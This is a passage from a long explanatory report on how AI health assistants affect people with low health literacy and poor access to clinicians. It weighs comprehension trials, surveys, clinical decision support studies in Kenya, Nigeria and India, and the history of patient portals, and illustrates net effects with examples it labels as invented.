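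The trial did not test the recommended sixth-grade level, and it changed only the reading grade. Clinicians who want to be understood also put the most important instruction first, leave out what the patient doesn't need, and check what the patient has taken in. Replacing "hypertension" with "high blood pressure" probably doesn't help much if the assistant still puts the advice in the ninth paragraph.

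People can also feel that they have understood an answer when they haven't. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) scored the answers used in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* with a standard readability formula, which gives harder text lower scores. The AI answers averaged between 21 and 30, which is typical of academic writing, yet participants rated their own understanding at about 4.5 out of 5. The formula is unreliable for answers of about 40 words that contain the names of diseases, so it may exaggerate the difficulty, but the participants' ratings don't prove that they understood.

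### When an assistant rewrites a medical text

People also use assistants to explain what a clinician has already written, such as a scan report. This is safer than giving advice because the correct information is already on the page, and trial results are fairly encouraging.

In the largest of these studies, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), from Google, 4,563 people read either an original text or an AI-simplified version and then answered multiple-choice questions. Those who read the simplified version got 3.9 percentage points more of the questions right. The 31 texts covered law, finance and philosophy as well as biology and medical research, so the result is not specific to health advice. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, members of the public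 and healthcare students understood an AI-written hospital letter better than the traditional one.

The benefit was smaller for a brain scan report. Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, showed 803 people recruited online either the original report or a version simplified by ChatGPT 5.2. People who read the simplified report averaged 5.78 out of 7 on a quiz, compared with 5.61 for the original, or about one extra correct answer for every six readers. Anxiety was about the same in both groups.

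These participants had little room to improve, since more than 80% had a degree and readers of the original report already got 80% of the marks. People with low health literacy might gain more because they start lower, or less if they struggle with unfamiliar ideas rather than unfamiliar words. Alarifi and colleagues gave everyone a health literacy test that could have helped to answer this, but the analyses they describe compare the two reports across all participants, not by literacy level.

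Another trial, *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* (Devane, Pope and colleagues, 2026), tested only whether AI-assisted summaries were no worse than human ones. The 465 participants read summaries of medical evidence that were either written with ChatGPT and checked by people, or written by people and already published. Comprehension was 88.9% for the AI-assisted summaries and 89.0% for the human ones. The trial admitted only people who rated their English reading at 7 out of 10 or better, which excluded many of the people who most need plain summaries.

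Before the trial, Devane and colleagues found and corrected numerical errors in the AI-assisted summaries. Someone who pastes a scan report into a chatbot at home has nobody to check the answer for errors, and a clear explanation with a wrong number may be more dangerous than an unclear one that sends the reader to a doctor. Readers in the trial also could not tell which summaries AI had helped write. They thought it had helped with 56% of the AI-assisted summaries and 55% of the others.

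Other research measures only how people feel about the text. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* found that simplified descriptions of treatment apps for insomnia and nicotine dependence made readers feel they understood more, but did not test what they had learned.

AI simplification therefore helps readers on average, usually by a modest amount. It plausibly helps people with low health literacy at least as much, which would be a benefit to weigh against the errors they face. But the trials with health texts don't establish this, because they tested mostly good readers or did not compare the benefit by health literacy.

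### Whether he doubts it

Suppose instead that the assistant wrongly tells the man to drink more water and wait a week. He is safe if he realises that this doesn't sound right.

Shekar and colleagues tested whether people can tell good medical answers from bad ones. They took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the model's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. In three experiments, each with about 100 members of the public, participants read a mix of doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and inaccurate AI answers.

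Participants correctly guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written the answer about half the time, as expected by chance, and were just as confident when they were wrong. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would probably follow those AI answers.

The "low accuracy" category was broad, however. It included answers that three physicians marked "maybe" accurate and one marked accurate, so some of the answers that people trusted may have been debatable rather than wrong. The doctors had typed their replies hastily, with misspellings and odd punctuation, which probably made the AI's tidy prose look better. Participants were also judging answers to other people's questions, whereas the man with the tablets knows things about his own illness that might make him suspicious.

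A smaller comparison had a similar result. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.0 vague, incomplete questions like those of people trying to diagnose themselves. Experts and non-experts both judged 31% of the 94 answers to be correct, and the two groups agreed on only 34%. If both figures refer to the same answers, the groups disagreed on about two thirds of them. The figures don't show which group was more lenient.

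In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) analysed 866 conversations in which 802 American adults used Gemini 2.5 Flash in Google's health app to prepare for real medical appointments. Some participants got the model with minimal instructions, and others got a version that guided them through the preparation step by step. After the guided version, 74% felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57% after the minimal one. Clinicians who did not know the study's design also judged the guided conversations more comprehensive.

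So users and clinicians preferred the same version on average. But when Tan and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings conversation by conversation, they found no significant correlation. They conclude that patients and clinicians judge different aspects of quality, which is probably true, since only the patient knows whether they feel ready. The same result would also be expected if users couldn't tell a thorough conversation from a thin one. The study provides little evidence about whether users notice danger, because clinicians rated nearly all the conversations as safe.

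The study also provides little evidence about health literacy. Participants had to speak English and use an Android phone, and the main analysis included only 13% of the 5,960 people assigned to a version. Tan and colleagues looked for characteristics associated with feeling prepared, and they included age and sex but not education. Clinicians graded only completed conversations, but participants abandoned 42% of conversations, and some may have stopped because they were struggling.

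The headline results of all these studies pool everyone, so they don't show whether people with low health literacy are worse than others at spotting errors. They probably are worse when an error contradicts something a better-informed person would know. There may be no gap when even well-informed people can't spot the error, as with a plausible but wrong dose of an unfamiliar drug.

### How much people trust assistants

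Distrusting assistants in general may protect people from errors they can't recognise, but it will also lead them to ignore good advice. In KFF's poll from early 2026, 69% of adults who had used AI for physical health in the past year trusted AI tools at least "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of adults who had not.

Gallup's figures look very different. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report on a survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 33% trusted the information, 34% distrusted it, and 33% did neither. Only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy.

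The two surveys conflict less than they first appear to. KFF's 69% includes people with only "a fair amount" of trust, and many of them would probably choose a neutral answer if a survey offered one, as Gallup's did. KFF's other results also suggest lukewarm approval from users, most of whom seem to regard assistants as useful but fallible. Of those who had used AI for physical health, 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but only 19% were very satisfied.

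That attitude is sensible, but it doesn't tell them which answers to doubt. Someone who trusts every answer a fair amount will treat good and bad answers alike. People would be better protected if they trusted wrong answers less, but neither survey measured whether they do. The published results also don't compare trust between people with high and low health literacy.

### Why unsafe advice goes unreported

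Raynes and Maese also found that 11% of recent users believed AI had given them unsafe advice. This sounds like an estimate of how often assistants give unsafe advice, but it depends just as much on whether people recognise it:

**Share reporting unsafe advice = share who received it and recognised it + share who mistook safe advice for unsafe**

Suppose 20% of users in each of two groups receive unsafe advice, and that 60% of those users recognise it in the group with high health literacy, but only 25% do in the group with low health literacy. Suppose also that 2% of each group wrongly believe that safe advice was unsafe. Then 14% of the first group would report unsafe advice, compared with 7% of the second. A pollster would conclude that assistants were twice as dangerous for people with high health literacy, although both groups had received unsafe advice at the same rate and the second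 was much less able to protect itself.

Those percentages are invented, but there is little doubt about the direction of the distortion. The people most likely to be harmed by an unsafe answer are those who don't recognise it, and they will tell a pollster that nothing went wrong. Some may eventually discover the error when it harms them, but a person whose condition slowly worsens may never connect it with a chatbot.

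Such a survey is even less likely to pick up omissions. Gallup asked about advice that people believed was unsafe, and readers can't report a missing warning if they don't know it's missing. If the assistant explains several causes of dizziness well but never mentions tablets, the man will probably be satisfied with the answer.

The 11% figure could also overstate the real danger. Some users will have called advice unsafe because it contradicted their doctor, a relative or something they had read, and sometimes the assistant will have been right. To estimate the true rate, clinicians would need to review the conversations of a sample of users, including those who had no complaint.

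### What he does

Experiments on how people act usually ask them what they would do. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each of 600 German residents one of 27 symptom descriptions written by real patients who were deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and looking after themselves, then chose again after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker that works through a structured set of questions.

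| Advice shown | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |

ChatGPT's advice made no difference to accuracy. People may have ignored it, or it may have corrected about as many decisions as it spoiled. Average accuracy would be the same either way. The advice dates from early 2024 or before, and current models may do better. Language models in general had only a moderate advantage over members of the public at the time. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, put the models' accuracy on such decisions at 58% to 76%, compared with 47% to 62% for the public.

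The result for Ada shows that people change their minds when they see advice. In earlier research, Ada had been right about 19 of the same 27 cases, or 70%. If it did as well this time, people who always followed it would have reached 70%, so participants got about two thirds of the possible improvement. This willingness to follow advice helps when the advice is right, but it would also spread errors.

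Participants saw finished results and did not talk to either system, so the experiment leaves out the earlier steps, where the man might forget his tablets or overlook a question. It also does not address the central question of who is most at risk. Kopka and colleagues recorded education, and more than half of the participants had a degree. But their main analysis compared only the two systems, before and after the advice, and they do not list health literacy among their measures.

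In their interviews with 24 other people, some interviewees considered the system superior to themselves because they lacked medical knowledge, which suggests that people with low health literacy might follow wrong advice more often. Others distrusted such systems or feared a wrong diagnosis. People tended to accept a recommendation if it fitted what they already knew, and conflicting recommendations made them more inclined to see a doctor. Someone who knows little has less to compare the advice with, and may either accept it or go straight to a professional, which is safe for people who can get an appointment. However, 17 of the 24 were graduates, and all came from the interviewers' own families, friends and wider networks.

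Not all research on intentions suggests that people overtrust chatbots. According to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, people in some experiments said they would be less likely to follow advice from a chatbot than from a physician. The review notes that this evidence also rests largely on stated intentions rather than observed behaviour.

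A trial of whether people with low health literacy act on more errors would not need to be very large. In the invented example of Groups A and B, 60% of one group and 40% of the other acted on an error. If researchers showed one planted error to about 100 people with low health literacy and 100 with adequate health literacy, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. They would have to tell all participants about the error immediately afterwards, and recruiting people with low health literacy would take more effort than using an ordinary online panel.

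### Teaching people which questions to ask

If people can't reliably spot a bad answer, it might be easier to teach them which questions not to ask. Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested this in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* with Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education, a group that most of the other trials underrepresent. Participants saw a short animation, a set of images or no educational material, then rated how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT various health questions, including higher-risk ones that would normally need a clinician's judgment.

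Among the 592 people analysed, the average intention to ask higher-risk questions was 3.12 out of 5 for those shown no material, 2.69 for those shown the images and 2.42 for those shown the animation. Intention to ask lower-risk questions did not change, which is encouraging because it means the materials did not put people off ChatGPT altogether. An earlier account of the trial, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, reports that people who saw either kind of material knew more about ChatGPT and trusted its answers less.

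But people don't always do what they say they intend to. Someone who has just watched an animation about the risks of asking ChatGPT can guess which answer the researchers hope for, and may still open the app at 2am with chest pain. A fall of 0.7 points on a five-point scale also doesn't show how many fewer questions people will ask, so the effect on exposure is unknown.

It is also unclear whether the materials work for people with limited health literacy. About 17% of participants, roughly 100 people, had limited or marginal health literacy. That left about 35 in each of the three groups, so a comparison by literacy could have detected only a very large difference.

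Asking fewer higher-risk questions is an improvement only if people get a better answer somewhere else. Someone with chest pain who rings a nurse instead of asking ChatGPT is safer, but someone who has no nurse to ring and decides to wait and see may be worse off than if they had asked.

<!-- Bean and colleagues (S7) left out: the researcher's note says the tool barred the study's preprint, and it was not possible to tell whether that bar also covers the published version. -->

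## Access to clinicians and what happens to an uncorrected error

The man with the new blood pressure tablets may still be fine even if he believes the assistant's advice to drink more water and wait a week. If he rings a nurse line, the nurse will probably ask what medicines he takes. If he goes to the pharmacy, the pharmacist may notice the new prescription and ask how he is getting on with it. If he already has a check-up that week, the doctor can measure his blood pressure and find it too low. They can catch the assistant's error without knowing he consulted it, because they ask their own questions or examine him.

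A man with no insurance and no regular doctor has fewer of these chances. He may be unable to afford a visit, the nearest clinic may be an hour away, or the first appointment may be in three weeks. He waits, and on the sixth day he faints on the stairs. A hospital doctor then works out the cause, but the harm has already happened, so the error doesn't count as caught. Poor access therefore lowers the catch rate. It also raises severity, because an illness usually gets worse the longer it goes untreated.

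How much access matters depends on how fast the illness develops. Someone having a severe allergic reaction has no time for an appointment, however good their insurance. Someone with a very slow-growing skin cancer has a fair chance of having the error corrected even if they see a doctor only once a year. Access probably makes the biggest difference for problems that worsen over days or weeks, such as a kidney infection or a diabetic foot ulcer.

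Nobody seems to have measured how often clinicians catch errors made by the AI assistants the public uses. Surveys measure something related, whether people see a professional after consulting an assistant.

### Follow-up visits and skipped visits

In KFF's early 2026 poll, 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health in the past year said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health. Clinicians probably catch a smaller share of dangerous errors than these figures suggest, because a follow-up may come too late, the clinician may miss the problem, and people wrongly reassured by an assistant have the least reason to book an appointment.

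KFF breaks follow-up down only by age. Among adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had used it without seeing a professional afterwards, so only about four in ten of these users followed up. Young users also have more trouble getting care. Of those under 30 who used AI for health, 38% said the lack of a regular provider or an appointment was a major reason for using it, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. But young people are healthier and often have less need to follow up, so the age gap in follow-up is weak evidence about access.

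In a survey from October to December 2025, Gallup asked recent users whether, in the past 30 days, AI advice had led them not to see a provider they otherwise would have seen. Raynes and Maese report that 14% said yes, which they project to about 14 million adults.

That projection implies about 100 million recent users, but West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), a release about the same survey, puts the number of adults who have ever used AI for health at just over 66 million. The skipped-visit question went to a broader group. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* lists a sample of 2,407 for that question, or 43% of the 5,660 people surveyed, while only 25% of adults said they had used AI for health. One possible explanation is that some people remembered reading a search summary only when a question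 mentioned it. If the 14% applied only to the 66 million, about 9 million people would have skipped a visit.

West Health also says that 84% of recent users still saw a provider. This is probably the share who answered "no" to the question about skipping a visit. Someone who never intended to see a doctor would also answer "no", so the 84% can't show how many people had a clinician check the advice.

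Neither Gallup's article nor West Health's release breaks skipped visits down by income or insurance, and such a breakdown could be misleading. People can skip a visit only if they would otherwise have made one, and someone who can't afford a doctor often wouldn't have. The poorest users might therefore report fewer skipped visits than well-insured users while getting much less care.

Skipping a visit is harmful only if the person needed it. If an assistant correctly tells someone that a cold will pass, that person saves a fee and a morning off work, and somebody else can have the appointment. In the same survey, 19% of users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, though they may have been wrong about that. To count the harmful cases, researchers would have to find out what was wrong with the people who stayed at home.

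### Cost as a reason for asking

Lower-income users are more likely to turn to AI because of the cost of care. Gallup found that 32% of recent users in households with incomes under $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households with $180,000 or more. In KFF's poll, 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000 called the cost of a provider a major reason for using AI, compared with 19% of all users, and one in four of the lower-income users cited having no regular provider.

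Cost leads these people to ask an AI assistant and also makes it harder for them to check the answer. They may also be less sure of their own judgment. In KFF's May poll, people with degrees and people with incomes of $90,000 or more were more confident than others that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true. That confidence may be misplaced, but people who doubt their own judgment have more reason to ask a professional, and many of them can't afford to.

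Most people who use assistants for health do so for reasons other than lack of access to a clinician. In Gallup's survey, 71% wanted a quick answer and 67% were curious about what AI would say, while 14% could not pay for a visit and 16% could not get access to a provider. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 22% of adults, about two thirds of health users, used chatbots to get information at little or no cost, but this does not show that they had no alternative. A commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, summarised in GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026), argues that growing reliance on chatbots is a sign of failing access to care, which fits about a third of the poorest users but not most users.

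### When the alternative is no advice

People without a doctor may suffer most from an assistant's errors and still gain most from using it. Without the assistant, many of them would search the web, ask a relative or do nothing, and an assistant that is usually right could easily be better than any of these.

AI health advice may sometimes be better than advice from the professionals within reach. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings*, a study from Rwanda, found that AI answers to community health workers' questions outperformed answers from local experts. The study tested single questions and answers, so its results do not guarantee that patients would benefit.

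The net effect of an assistant is the difference between how a group fares with it, errors included, and how the group would have fared otherwise:

**Net effect = outcome with the assistant − outcome without it**

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each group has 100 people with an illness that needs prompt treatment. The same assistant tells 80% of each group to get care and wrongly reassures the other 20%, and everyone tries to follow its advice.

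| | Poor access | Good access |
|---|---|---|
| Would get treatment in time without the assistant | 40 | 80 |
| Of these, wrongly reassured by the assistant | 8 | 16 |
| Of those wrongly reassured, nobody catches the error in time | 6 | 4 |
| Would have waited, but the assistant tells them to get care | 48 | 16 |
| Of those told to get care, manage to get it in time | 16 | 12 |
| **Get treatment in time with the assistant** | **50** | **88** |
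| **Net effect** | **+10** | **+8** |

In the group with poor access, six people lose treatment because the assistant wrongly reassured them and nobody corrected the error. But 60 people in this group would have waited without the assistant, and it tells 48 of them to get care. A third of those, 16 people, get treatment in time. The number who get treatment in time rises from 40 to 50. In the group with good access, four people lose treatment because of errors and 12 gain it because of good advice.

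Errors do more damage in the group with poor access, but that group also gains slightly more. It remains far worse off, with 50 people getting timely treatment compared with 88 in the other group.

The assistant also wrongly reassures 12 people with poor access who would have waited anyway. An audit would rightly count those answers as errors, but they don't change what happens to those 12 people. False reassurance harms people who would otherwise have sought care, and more of them are in the group with good access. That group avoids most of the harm only because someone catches three quarters of the errors.

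The result depends heavily on whether people can act on good advice. If only four of the 48 got care, the total for the group with poor access would fall to 38, and its members would have been better off without the assistant. A lack of clinicians leaves bad answers uncorrected, and it also makes a good answer less useful when that answer is "see a doctor today". The case for assistants is stronger when people can carry out the advice themselves, for example by mixing a rehydration drink correctly.

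The example also leaves out everyone who did not need care. ChatGPT Health often told these people to see a doctor anyway, and lacking insurance or transport made no significant difference. A full calculation would subtract the cost of the unnecessary visits from the gain.

To measure an assistant's net effect on health, researchers would have to compare people who have it with similar people who use their usual alternatives, and follow both groups long enough to see who gets better. Comparing the assistant's answers with a doctor's can't establish this effect. They would have to do the study among people with poor access to clinicians, because the usual alternatives differ so much with access.

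### Tools that clinicians use

Most of the best evidence from under-served settings comes from studies of tools for clinicians. The patients in these studies have already reached a health worker, which many ChatGPT users can't do. The studies are still useful because they measure how well clinicians filter out bad advice and whether better advice leads to better health.

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat patients independently. Its AI Consult tool reads the officer's notes and suggests corrections. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who credits the tool with helping her find signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home.

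For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024 in which officers had used an early version of AI Consult. In 115 visits (7.8%), the tool made a recommendation that could harm the patient. The officers ignored 48 of these recommendations (42%), partly adopted 42 and fully adopted 25. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

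In the review, the tool removed or reduced a risk in the officer's original plan in 118 visits, while its harmful advice reached the final notes in 67. This suggests a net benefit if the risks were about equally serious, but the totals don't show whether they were. Physicians also found a safety concern in 547 of the original notes, more than a third, so care without the AI was far from safe.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a later, larger study of 39,849 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

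*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of whether the tool improved patients' health. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure in the AI group were 0.77 times those in the control group, but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, a range that includes no difference. Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference partly because the two groups drew their patients from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group.

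The trial's results are therefore compatible with a substantial benefit, no benefit or a slight harm. The officers' notes clearly improved, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Reviewers examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only about a fifth. The reviewers judged 72% of the officers' decisions on whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. Since nearly all the advice was good, most of these mistakes must have involved ignoring at least part of it.

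Health workers in Nigeria also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 patient visits at two clinics in Kano. A community health worker wrote a care plan and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient, provided the treatment, and later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

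The workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the physician's. They knew a physician would treat every patient, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, if people with three years of health training can barely tell which advice to follow, there is little reason to expect patients to do better alone.

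Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the plans revised with AI, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. An assistant can make a plan look better on paper without making it fit the patient better. The same could easily happen when researchers judge public chatbots by grading transcripts.

### Services that patients use

The evidence on tools that patients use directly is thinner. At Noora Health, a non-profit organisation, nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month over WhatsApp, mostly from families of pregnant women and newborns in India. Software flags emergencies among the messages so that nurses can deal with them first. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisation switched from a language model that made the whole decision to a two-step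 system, in which a model picks out the symptoms and fixed rules written by clinicians determine whether they amount to an emergency.

In a test of 427 messages, 147 of them emergencies, the old system missed about 64 emergencies and the new one missed about 28. The published scores imply that nearly four in ten of the new system's alarms in the test were false. In use, the new system has handled 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them. Jagga and colleagues report false alarms at 17.8% and no increase in missed emergencies, but these figures depend on nurses correcting the labels, and the team acknowledges that nurses make mistakes under time pressure. They do not report what happened to the patients.

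If Noora's software misses an emergency, a nurse still handles the family's message and can override the software, a safeguard that ChatGPT users lack. This remote check suits people who live far from a clinic, although someone has to pay the nurses. *MATRI* (2026) describes a chatbot for pregnant women in India that would answer patients itself. Its developers tested it on past questions, and their partners have since begun a pilot.

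Most people in poorer countries who ask an AI about their health use an ordinary chatbot whose answers nobody checks. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 15,555 conversations about health. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored these conversations for safety and rated 21% to 26% of them in each country as high-risk, including between a third and a half of those about symptoms or existing conditions.

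These rates are not comparable with the share of unsafe answers in an audit, because each conversation got the score of its worst reply, so longer conversations had more chances to fail. If people had longer conversations with newer models, this may help explain why the high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The volunteers were also active, digitally skilled users, and no clinician checked the scores.

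One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found that in 56 of them ChatGPT failed to refer the person to a professional or played down the problem's urgency. As a result of this kind of error, the person also doesn't see someone who might catch the mistake. But adding "see a doctor" to every answer would improve the safety score without helping users who have no doctor to see. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella measured risk, not health, so we can't tell from their study whether these users would have been better off without ChatGPT.

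Two randomised trials compared people who used chatbots with people who did not, with different results. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, participants with a chatbot identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, written by the chatbot's developers, reports that a chatbot designed with local residents improved health awareness and the quality of consultations in a trial of more than 2,100 participants in China. Those participants could also take lessons on using the chatbot, and it prepared them for care that was available. Neither trial shows how an assistant affects the health of someone who can't see a clinician.

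A trial to answer this would have to be large. If 2% of people have a bad outcome, as in the Kenyan trial, detecting a fall to 1.5% would take about 11,000 people in each arm. Researchers also can't stop a control group from opening a free app. They could randomly encourage some people to use an assistant, but if that raised use by only 30 percentage points, the trial would need about 130,000 people in each arm. A more practical trial would enrol people who have just fallen ill, among whom bad outcomes are more common, and measure how soon those who need treatment get it. A third arm with a free nurse line would show whether the assistant is better than an alternative a health system could realistically offer.

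### Could cheap advice entrench the lack of care?

Even if an assistant helps someone today, it might make a clinic less likely to open nearby. Barnhart and colleagues (2026) make this argument about ChatGPT Health in *Solidarity or Segregation?*, a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. They describe a "solidarity gap" between the ideal of sharing the costs and benefits of health care and the uneven support people get. They argue that ChatGPT Health could widen this gap by appearing to meet needs that it leaves unmet. Some people would get clinicians who use AI while others would get only a chatbot, and governments would face less pressure to pay for clinics, staff and insurance.

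Barnhart and colleagues also argue that people with poor access to clinicians lack the safety nets that would otherwise catch and correct errors. The surveys on cost make this plausible, but nobody has measured how the rate at which errors are caught differs between people with good and poor access. Barnhart and colleagues separate documented problems, such as the shortage of rural care, from risks they only anticipate, such as government complacency.

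In one of their examples, a patient who can't afford a medicine asks what happens after a missed dose. The assistant accurately replies that the immediate risk is low, and the patient then feels free to skip more doses. A count of consequential errors might miss this case, although it would include an answer that left out the danger of repeatedly missing doses. The net effect again depends on what the patient would have done otherwise. Many people already ration medicines because of cost, and a good answer could steer them away from skipping the ones that are most dangerous to miss.

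Two tiers of care also existed long before chatbots. The viewpoint notes that more than 150 American rural hospitals have closed or stopped inpatient care since 2010, and ChatGPT did not exist for most of that time. Insurance subsidies expired at the end of 2025 after a dispute over public spending. OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT is closing gaps in access could encourage complacency, but that doesn't show that a government would close a clinic because of it, and the viewpoint gives no example of one doing so.

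If it did happen, the loss could cancel the benefit fairly quickly. In the invented example, the assistant raised the number of people with poor access who got timely treatment from 40 to 50. Suppose cuts to clinics reduced access by a quarter, so that only 30 would get timely treatment without the assistant, and only a quarter of those it told to get care got it, instead of a third. About 40 people would then get timely treatment with the assistant, the same number as before anyone had one.

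The two arguments are compatible because one is about what happens to a person tonight with the clinics that exist, and the other is about which clinics will exist in ten years. Withholding assistants now would protect people from the long-term danger only if it led someone to build clinics, and nothing suggests that it would.

In their viewpoint article, Barnhart and colleagues recommend that assistants hand people over to human services, much as Noora's software passes urgent messages to a nurse. That would directly raise the share of errors that get caught. They also say nobody should use ChatGPT Health for triage until it meets a set standard of accuracy, which is harder to justify for people with no other source of advice. In the invented example, this rule would save the six people whom the assistant wrongly kept from treatment, but 16 others would miss treatment that its advice had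 led them to seek.

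## What patient portals, telehealth and web search showed

No one can yet observe how ten years of health advice from AI assistants will affect the gap between well-served and badly served patients, but patient portals, telehealth and web search have existed for at least that long. Supporters hoped each would make information or care easier to reach, and researchers have since studied which groups used it. Few of these studies measured whether health improved or worsened, so they are better evidence of unequal use than of unequal harm.

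### Three theories of unequal benefit

In 1971, Julian Tudor Hart, a GP in a Welsh mining village, proposed the inverse care law: good medical care tends to be least available where people need it most, and market forces make this worse. If unequal availability is the main problem, giving everyone the same tool should help a good deal.

In 1970, University of Minnesota researchers Phillip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien suggested that people of higher social status pick up new information from the mass media faster than others do. Under this "knowledge-gap hypothesis", more information can widen the gap in knowledge even if everyone learns something.

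Public health researchers call it "intervention-generated inequality" when a programme improves health on average but helps better-off people more, because they are more likely to hear about it, sign up and keep going. *Perspectives of Spanish-Speaking Caregivers on Pediatric Patient Portal Use* applies the idea to patient portals.

All three theories are about who gains from a tool. They don't predict who its errors harm, because a group that hardly uses the tool gets few of its benefits but is also exposed to few of its errors.

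### Getting into a patient portal

A patient portal is a secure website or app where patients can see their records and message their clinicians. In 2014, 42% of US adults said a provider or insurer had offered them online access to their records, and 25% had used it in the past year. By 2024, those figures had risen to 77% and 65% (Richwine, 2025, *Individuals’ Access and Use of Patient Portals and Smartphone Health Apps, 2024*). To benefit, a patient has to be offered access, enrol, log in and understand what is there, and groups can fall behind at any of these steps.

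Maini, Gilotra and Sadigh (2025), in *Patient Factors Associated With the Use of Online Portal Health Information*, analysed a 2022 national survey of 5,958 adults. After adjustment for other characteristics, college graduates were 7 percentage points more likely than other adults to have been offered access to a patient portal, and insured adults were 11 points more likely than uninsured adults. Hispanic adults were 7 points less likely than non-Hispanic adults. Adults with a medical condition were 10 points more likely than healthy adults to have been offered access, presumably because they see doctors more often. Offers were therefore more common among ill adults, contrary to a simple reading of the inverse care law, but also among insured and more educated adults.

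Some of these gaps may have narrowed. *Addressing Disparities in Diabetes Management Through Novel Approaches to Encourage Technology Adoption* cites an earlier national survey in which Black patients had 0.59 times the odds of white patients of getting an offer, and Hispanic patients 0.47 times the odds of non-Hispanic patients. In the 2022 data, Maini and colleagues found no significant gap between Black and white adults, but the gap for Hispanic adults remained. The two analyses adjusted for different factors, so comparing them gives only weak evidence of a trend.

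Graduates were also 26 points more likely than other adults to have used a portal, but only 7 points more likely after adjustment. Adults who were confident filling out medical forms were 17 points more likely to have used one than those who were not, but adjustment reduced this gap to a non-significant 4 points. The adjusted gap may understate the effect of low health literacy, because Maini and colleagues adjusted for whether a clinician had offered or encouraged portal use, and clinicians may be less likely to do either for patients who struggle with forms.

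### The language of the login page

Chen, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Language Barriers and Access to Hospital Patient Portals in the US*, checked the portals of 511 hospitals in late 2024, choosing counties where many residents have limited English. Even there, 29% of hospitals had a portal in English only, 60% had one in English and Spanish, and 11% offered at least one more language. Only 24 hospitals offered the most common local language other than English and Spanish.

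These figures probably overstate the hospitals' language support, because Chen and colleagues looked only at the login page. A patient may log in using Spanish prompts and then find a test result in English. Multilingual portals were no more common in counties where a larger share of residents had limited English.

Research on a portal can also leave out people who can't use it. *Examining Whether Patient Portal and Video Visit Use Differs by Race* covers older Northern California members of Kaiser Permanente, a large health system. It includes only members who preferred written English, because the portal had only basic text in Spanish and did not work in any other language.

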